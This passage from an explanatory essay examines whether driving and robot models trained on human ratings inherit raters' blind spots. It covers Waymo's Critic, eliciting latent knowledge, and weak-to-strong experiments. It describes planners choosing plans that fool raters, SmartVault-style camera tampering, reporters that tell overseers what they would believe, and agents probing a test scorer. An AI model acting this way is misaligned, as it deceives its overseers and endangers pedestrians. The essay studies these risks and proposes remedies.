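If human scores supplied the reward, the raters' scores would determine everything a MuZero-style latent state had to represent. In the example, the state would have to distinguish the visible woman from the other three situations, which all score 9. It could represent a woman hidden by glare exactly as it represents an empty street. This holds only if the clip ends before she moves. If raters also scored what happened next and marked down a collision, the state would have to distinguish the hidden woman from an empty street, because the value covers later scores.

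| What trains the latent state | Situations it must tell apart |
|---|---|
| Road users' motion only | woman / empty kerb |
| Motion and human scores | visible woman / hidden woman / empty kerb |
| Human scores only | visible woman / everything else |

A state built around rewards can be unreliable even when the rewards are correct. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three simple games and used the learned models to predict the total reward of different ways of playing. The models became less accurate the more the play differed from that in their training data. A driving model trained this way on ratings would have the same weakness, in addition to any errors by the raters.

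### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Companies can also start from one large network and adapt it to several jobs, as Waymo does with the foundation model mentioned earlier. According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the model has one encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for unusual scenes. Both feed the decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws maps and proposes paths for the car. In the talk *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) likewise lists driving actions and predictions about other road users as outputs of one decoder.

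Waymo adapts this model into three kinds of large "Teacher" models. The Driver chooses actions, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic evaluates driving. Each Teacher then trains smaller "Student" models, which are efficient enough to run in cars or over huge numbers of simulated miles. The Critic's feedback helps train the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. The Critic also searches real drives for poor behavior. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and uses the Critic to check the result.

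In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that the Critic looks for problems ranging from safety and traffic violations to "how comfortable the braking feels". Comfort is a person's experience, so the Critic has to rely on somebody's opinion. That opinion could come from thousands of ratings, or from one engineer who sets a limit on how sharply the car may brake. Waymo doesn't say which, so the role of human ratings is still as unclear as it was after the December post.

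Waymo says it uses feedback from riders and communities, together with the Critic, to find drives worth examining. It then labels the data automatically and retrains its models. Human opinions therefore help select the training data, even if no rating is used as a label.

Waymo also doesn't say whether the adapted models share weights. The December post describes adapting the Foundation Model to each task and mentions separate Teachers, which suggests separate copies. In that case, training the Critic changes only the Critic's copy and doesn't affect how the Simulator predicts people. If the three models instead shared a core that kept learning from all of them, the Critic's loss could change those predictions. The December post says the architecture supports "full end-to-end signal backpropagation", but this describes connections within the Foundation Model and doesn't settle what happens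 between the adapted models. The August post refers to "specialized foundation models" in the plural, which doesn't settle it either.

Even separate copies have a common origin, so they may share blind spots. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Suppose the Driver misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians behind vans, and the Critic misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. If the Critic has inherited enough of the same blind spots to miss half the pedestrians that the Driver misses, both miss the same pedestrian once in 2,000 cases. Waymo has a further safeguard, a separate system in the car that checks proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither post reports how often the Critic misses what the Driver missed, which would show how independent the two are.

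Waymo's researchers have experimented with training a traffic model on preferences. In the talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke presents work on MotionLM, which predicts the paths of several road users in the way a language model predicts words. One slide shows a user ranking MotionLM's outputs, and another shows a simulated car that passed too close to a pedestrian before this training and yielded afterward. The title of the underlying paper refers to "implicit feedback" from recorded demonstrations, so the rankings in the experiments may not have come from people. If they did, people's judgments changed the predicted traffic itself, as in DLHF. The talk doesn't connect this research to the Critic.

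### What the backbone has already read

A network can also contain information about human judgments before its developers collect any ratings. A vision-language model such as Gemini learns from large amounts of text, and text on the web includes accident investigations, annotation guidelines, driving-test manuals and complaints about bad drivers. Representing what reviewers notice and object to helps a network predict such text, so it may learn to do this during training.

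Vanhoucke's talk gives an example of this knowledge in a model's output. When asked about a picture of an overturned car, a vision-language model describes the accident, then recommends slowing down, being ready to stop and perhaps choosing another route. It can describe careful driving without having been trained on driving scores.

As explained earlier, training on recorded motion does not push a network to learn raters' habits. If the network already has such knowledge, further training may overwrite it by accident or leave it in place, since nothing in particular pushes the network to remove it. If developers later add a score head, training may only have to connect the head to something the backbone already represents, which would take far fewer ratings than learning that representation from scratch.

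What a backbone has learned about reviewers in general may not predict the ratings of a particular company's raters well, just as GPT-5 predicted DriveJudge's preference labels poorly. A model could also answer questions about safety reviewers correctly without using that information to drive, choosing its path from the positions of the other cars instead.

### Success that can be decoded from frozen robot policies

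Researchers usually find out what a network represents by using a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal state while the network stays frozen. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether vision-language-action models trained only to imitate movements contain information about success.

The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer. Every frame of a failed attempt got the target 0. In a successful attempt of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ got

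$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

which rises to 1 at the end. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to predict this target. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the probe explained, for new attempts at familiar tasks and for unfamiliar tasks.

| Source of the features | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
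| $\pi_{0.5}$ (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own body readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The probes' scores depended on more than the task and the time step. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task at the same time step, and the probe for $\pi_{0.5}$ gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent with shuffled labels.

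The other rows of the table suggest that a probe could decode success from these robots' policies even if the policies had no internal judge of it. DINOv2 and CLIP have never controlled a robot, yet success is almost as easy to decode from them. Even a random projection, which has learned nothing, gets more than half of the way there. A picture of a plate in the right place contains the information that the task is nearly done, and any network that preserves enough of the picture preserves that information too. The probe learned from the outcome labels which pictures go with success, so the policy didn't need to learn this.

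Predictions of success should also depend on the goal. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image and swapped the instruction, the probe scored the original goal higher in only 53.7 percent of pairs. Another probe's average score was slightly higher with the swapped instruction. On a second robot benchmark, probes for $\pi_{0.5}$ did worse on unfamiliar tasks than always predicting the average. Success on unfamiliar tasks was also barely decodable from $\pi_0$, an earlier robot policy, with an $R^2$ of 0.07, so a network can apparently control a robot without making this information easy to decode.

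Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the probe could help choose movements. At each decision, they drew 16 possible movements from $\pi_{0.5}$, tried the first five actions of each in the simulator, and used the probe to help select one. Success on the plate task rose to 44.3 percent, compared with 33.7 percent when the choice among the 16 was random and 26.7 percent when the policy acted normally. Success also rose on a wine-rack task but hardly changed on a drawer task. The probe can't be credited with the whole gain, because the selector also used the simulator's reward and picked movements that had already succeeded there if it found any. More importantly, the researchers added the selection step themselves, so the experiment shows that a score decoded from the policy can be used to improve its choices, but not that the policy was already using such a score.

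Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the policies contain a true value function. Their labels also record whether a task succeeded in a simulator, so even a robot that did use this information would be predicting whether the task succeeds rather than a human judgment.

### Changing the state and watching what happens

To show that a driving network uses a predicted judgment, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the driving changes. The glare example suggests how. They would collect pairs of clips with the same street and the same pedestrian, where the rater could see her in one clip and not in the other. From these pairs, they would find a direction $w$ of length 1 in the latent state along which the predicted score changes while the predicted motion doesn't. Then they would give the network a new clip and replace its state $z$ with

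$$z' = z + \alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The camera and lidar data stay the same.

If the outputs of the heads that predict the pedestrian stay the same but the car now holds its speed, the car's choice depends on the predicted judgment. If the predicted pedestrian also changes, the car may be reacting to that instead, so the result doesn't show anything about raters. Researchers would also need to test random directions with the same $\alpha$, since any large enough change can make a network behave strangely, and keep the changes within the range that occurs in real clips.

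A negative result is weaker evidence, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere in its state, so that changing one copy has no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by transferring larger parts of the state from one clip of a pair to the other, but transferring more makes it harder to tell which part mattered.

Finding out whether human ratings have changed a model's scene predictions requires two training runs, one with the ratings and one without. Deleting the judgment model after training is a poor test, because the predictions cannot change if the world model was frozen, and may not change even after joint training, since the ratings have already altered the remaining weights. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* reports a comparison of the right kind, in which two copies of one pretrained model train for 30,000 more steps, one with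 gradients from the reward and one without any reward. Researchers could repeat this with human scores and test both copies on clips where glare hid a pedestrian from the raters. If the copy trained on scores predicted fewer people stepping out in those clips, and the two copies' predictions matched on other clips, the raters' blind spot would have affected the scene predictions.

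## Planning on predicted facts and planning on predicted judgments

If a score head rates a risky pass too highly, the mistake does no harm on the street while developers only read the score, but it matters once a planner uses the score to choose the car's actions. Developers have to define which action is best, using either predicted facts or predicted judgments.

### Two plans for passing the van

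Suppose the car's lidar glimpsed the woman before she moved behind the van, and the world model gives a 70 percent chance that she is still there. If she is, she steps out 16 percent of the time. The planner compares two plans. In plan A the car slows to 20 km/h and would hit her in 2 percent of the cases in which she steps out. In plan B it holds 40 km/h and would hit her in 40 percent of them. The collision risks are

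$$0.7 \times 0.16 \times 0.02 \approx 0.2\%, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.16 \times 0.40 \approx 4.5\%.$$

A rater who watches the front-camera video can't see behind the van. To this rater, plan A is a car that brakes for nothing, which earns a 7 out of 10, and plan B is a smooth pass, which earns a 9. A visible collision earns a 1. The expected scores are

$$0.998 \times 7 + 0.002 \times 1 \approx 7.0, \qquad 0.955 \times 9 + 0.045 \times 1 \approx 8.6.$$

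A planner that maximizes the predicted score chooses plan B. One that minimizes the seconds lost plus 10,000 times the collision risk chooses plan A, because that sum is about 25 for plan A (3 for delay plus 22 for collision risk) and 448 for plan B.

The first planner chooses plan B even though it predicts the woman as well as the second does, since both use the same world model. It also takes into account that the rater would object to a collision. But the lowest possible rating is 1, and the rater sees nothing wrong in the other 95.5 percent of passes, so plan B would lose only if a collision scored below about −38.

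Somebody also had to choose the figure of 10,000 by judging how much delay a collision is worth, but that judgment doesn't depend on what the front camera showed.

### Why more search widens the gap

Planners usually compare far more than two plans. A plan's predicted score is $Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the rater's error. A planner that picks the highest score favors plans with a high $E$ as well as plans with a high $Q$. The table gives the average results, in points above an average plan, if $Q$ and $E$ vary independently across plans and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point.

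| Plans compared | Predicted score of the chosen plan | True quality of the chosen plan | True quality of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

As search increases, the predicted score overstates the chosen plan's quality by a wider margin, and that plan falls further behind the best one. But the chosen plan still improves, so with errors like these a developer could reasonably keep searching.

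Search does serious damage when the scores of a few plans have very large errors. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 drives so close to the van that the camera never shows how near the car comes to the woman, and the rater would give it a 10. The chance that a search includes such a plan is about 1 percent with 10 random plans, 10 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 1,000. A planner that maximizes scores picks such a plan whenever the search includes one.

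Lang and colleagues prove that training on feedback from people who see only part of a scene can favor behavior that looks better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation. A planner can produce such behavior just by keeping the plan with the highest score, without any intention to deceive. Showing people the highest-scoring plans, as ReQueST does, catches mistakes they can recognize, but a rater who watches the same front-camera view of this plan will approve it again.

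### Asking the world model what it predicts

The world model in this example already contains the missing fact, so developers might add a head that answers "Is someone behind the van?" and have the planner use the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and colleagues, describes a planner of this kind. Its imaginary system, the SmartVault, guards a diamond. One model predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, a second predicts how people will judge the video, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted judgment. The search may find a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show an old picture. The first model must represent this tampering in some way to predict the video correctly.

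Developers train the question-answering head, called the reporter, on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right in hard ones. Correct answers in the easy cases can't show whether the reporter is a direct translator, which reports the facts, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

This ambiguity becomes a practical problem when a planner relies on the reporter. If the reporter is a translator, the search will reject plan B. If it is a simulator, the search will find plans that would fool a person, and the reporter's answers will indicate no problem with them.

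Christiano and colleagues test possible fixes by looking for a case in which each would fail. One fix is to have the person who sets up a trick also label it. For example, a car company could have staff place a dummy behind a van and write the label themselves. This rules out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that computes what the most careful person would conclude after considering every trick people can think of. That reporter fails only on tricks that nobody understands, so people can't stage the examples that would expose it.

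Another fix is to penalize complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But if the predictor's concepts are different enough from ours, the mapping could be more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

A third approach is to penalize reporters that depend on the predictor's last steps. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while a simulator seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond and decides later whether to steal it, so that what people will believe is settled before the theft.

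The Alignment Research Center, which made the argument, asked the public for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the video doesn't. A simulator can do this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many worlds that fit the video. Another proposal required similar answers in similar situations, because a simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes slightly too fast for the camera. This fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because adding "not" barely changes the state but describes a very different world. The organization awarded prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples already published, then found new ones.

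These counterexamples show that no fix is guaranteed to work, not that any of the failures is likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that still works for systems much more capable than people. A person behind a van is an easier case. People understand what it means for her to be there, staff can stage the scene, and many driving networks already output each road user's position, so the dictionary may be very short. The argument is stronger for a network that goes from camera images to steering without such outputs.

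Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system honest if its answers match its own beliefs about the world. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true can do just as well in training. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and lidar data to a person who can't interpret the lidar points, so the drone can have a much better estimate of where objects are even though both receive the same data.

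The theorem rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal state rather than relying only on its answers.

Researchers disagree about the underlying problem. The name "human simulator" suggests a reporter that aims to please the labeler. On another reading, the reporter has learned to reason from the video alone, roughly as a person would, because this was easier than learning to translate the predictor's state. It would then fail on hard questions whatever its aim, because it never uses the predictor's better information.

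Developers could help separate these readings by changing the part of the internal state that comes from the lidar and leaving the camera images alone. If the reporter's answers never change, it isn't using that part of the state. If they do change, but it still answers that nobody is behind the van whenever a rater would have missed her, it has probably learned to predict the rater. The second outcome is a serious possibility in driving, because real driving labels contain mistakes and training rewards copying them.

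### When labels and truth differ in experiments

The first large experiments on this used language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label data, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on the labels. They measured the result by

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

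where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. So it didn't simply learn to predict its supervisor, though it copied some of its supervisor's mistakes, since students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

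Students recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to a driving score. But the "truth" in that task is itself a human preference, so the result shows how hard it is to recover better judgments from worse ones, not how hard it is to recover facts.

Later work raised doubts about these results. In a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, only a variant of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a different explanation for the gains, that the supervisor and student have learned different things. A student that starts at 60 percent accuracy can then reach 75 percent with a supervisor at 70 percent by combining what both have learned. If that's right, not all of the gains come from knowledge the student already had.

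Burns and colleagues also warn that their student may not have been able to easily represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future systems will probably represent human behavior well. In their experiments, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. A rater's failure to see behind a van seems easy to imitate, because the van is plainly visible in the image.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the question and make a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". For example, when the name is "Bob", the model accepts an addition only if the first digit of the result is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the models' internal states using only Alice's easy questions, then tested the probes on Bob's hard ones.

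The training data allowed a probe to learn either the truth or what the model was about to say, because the two are the same for Alice. They differ for Bob, and there the probes' outputs mostly matched the truth, especially in the middle layers. Given one true and one false statement from Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own labels ranked the true one higher 53 percent of the time. The upper bound was 87 percent, set by a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions. The best method recovered 75 percent of the difference between these two figures. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89 percent.

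So a network can keep the fact available even when its output copies a labeler's mistake. That is encouraging for driving systems, but these models had learned the facts from ordinary text before a small amount of further training taught them Bob's mistakes. A network trained only on scores, as in the MuZero-style example, might never have represented the hidden woman.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling the model who is judging it. In their main experiment, a language model checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition. The model earns 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ points for accepting one. The value of $s$, between 0.5 and 1.5, represents how easily the evaluator is fooled. Each question comes with a description of the evaluator. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who is never fooled, a kind the model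 had not seen in training.

The rate of false agreement was 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6 percent for one whose descriptions were shuffled. That 21.6 percent is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the description in six of them and failed to in the other three. The task was also easier than it looks, because for every $s$ below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it. The model only had to extend a pattern it had seen rewarded, whereas raters who can't see behind the van provide no examples of that pattern.

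In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automatic grader judged 64.8 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without the labels. The model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels prevented less than half the drop.

### Do these results apply to cars and robots?

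The AI testing organization METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that language agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. A driving planner has far fewer ways to investigate how it is scored, because it chooses among paths for the next few seconds and can't read about its raters, write programs or open the ratings database.

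But a driving system doesn't need any of those abilities to choose plan B. The two-plan example requires only a score with a systematic error and a search over plans, and driving systems can have both. The language experiments don't show how much of the labelers' error a driving network would learn. The visible van makes the error easy to copy, but recorded motion gives a driving network a steady supply of correct answers about where people go, which a language model trained on text lacks. Driving networks may also learn more of the error as companies build them on language models, which already contain knowledge of how people judge. None of the language experiments involved a vehicle or robot, so they are better evidence about what can happen than about how often it would.

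Physical outcomes also expose many driving mistakes that would go uncorrected in a chatbot. With plan B, the car hits someone in 4.5 percent of such passes, so 100 simulated passes would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one collision, provided that the simulated woman behaves realistically. Similarly, if a robot's attempt is labeled a success but the shirt falls off the table or the box won't close, the outcome shows that the label is wrong. Outcomes help less with rare dangers. If the risk of a collision were one in a million per pass, a company would need about 3 million passes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

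Predicting judgments can also make a system safer. A robot that predicts its operator's concern can ask for help before anything goes wrong, as the household robots in Sirius-Fleet do. If the prediction is too high, the operator wastes some time, and if it is too low, the robot is no worse off than without it, as long as people don't watch the robot less closely because they trust it to ask for help.

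The benefit depends on keeping the alarm out of the planner's objective. If developers penalize each call for help, the planner will search for plans that keep predicted concern low. Plan B keeps it very low because an operator watching the front camera wouldn't be worried. Like the car that waits at the crossing forever, a car following plan B avoids takeovers, but it keeps driving.

### Remedies and their costs

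The most direct remedy is to show labelers more. Suppose raters also get an overhead replay built from the lidar. If the woman is there, they now give plan A a 9 and plan B a 3, and if nobody is there, the scores stay at 7 and 9. Leaving out the rare collisions, the averages become

$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 7 = 8.4, \qquad 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 9 = 4.8,$$

and the planner that maximizes scores chooses plan A.

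At one extra minute per clip, the replay adds about 1,670 hours for 100,000 clips. Developers also have to turn the lidar data into something people can read, which is the problem in the drone example. Raters may then blame the car for missing things that its sensors couldn't have detected at the time. Christiano and colleagues have a more basic objection, that a sufficiently capable planner may also find plans that fool the additional sensors. A car that can only choose its path will find fewer such plans than a system that can tamper with cameras, but there will still be places that no sensor covers.

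Lang and Forré's proposal avoids some of this work by treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. Finding out what people believed is generally difficult, but it is easier for driving companies because they know which video each rater watched and can calculate from the lidar which road users were visible in it. They could then treat a 9 for plan B as a rating of "held speed past an empty kerb", and leave it out when scoring passes where someone was behind the van. They would still need other ratings for those passes, and the calculation doesn't show whether a rater noticed someone who was visible.

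Developers could add a rule-based check to the learned score without collecting new ratings. The check could reject every plan with a predicted collision risk above 0.5 percent, including plan B, and the score would choose among the rest. But if raters prefer a plan just under the limit, a search over many plans will tend to find it, even though it has more than twice the risk of plan A. Fixed rules also reject sensible driving in unusual situations, which is why Sun and colleagues trained DriveJudge to switch them off then. The check depends on accurate risk predictions. A world model trained partly on ratings may underestimate the danger behind vans for the same reason as the raters, so the risk estimate should come from a model that never trained on ratings.

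Finally, developers can build test scenes where they know the labeler is wrong, as Mallen and colleagues did with Bob. On a closed track, staff would place a moving dummy behind a van, record its position, and have raters score the car's pass using video from the front camera. Developers would keep the scenes in which the raters missed the dummy and run the planner on them. If the planner prefers the same plans as the raters, its score has the same blind spot as their ratings. Testing on held-out labelers wouldn't reveal this, because every rater who watches that video misses the dummy.

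Such scenes are expensive, and developers need many of them before they can trust a clean result. If the planner picks the dangerous plan in 1 percent of scenes, developers need about 300 scenes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Once they train on a scene, it no longer works as a test. The scenes also cover only the mistakes that the staff thought of, so the test set should include some that the planner finds by searching for plans with both a high predicted score and a high predicted collision risk.
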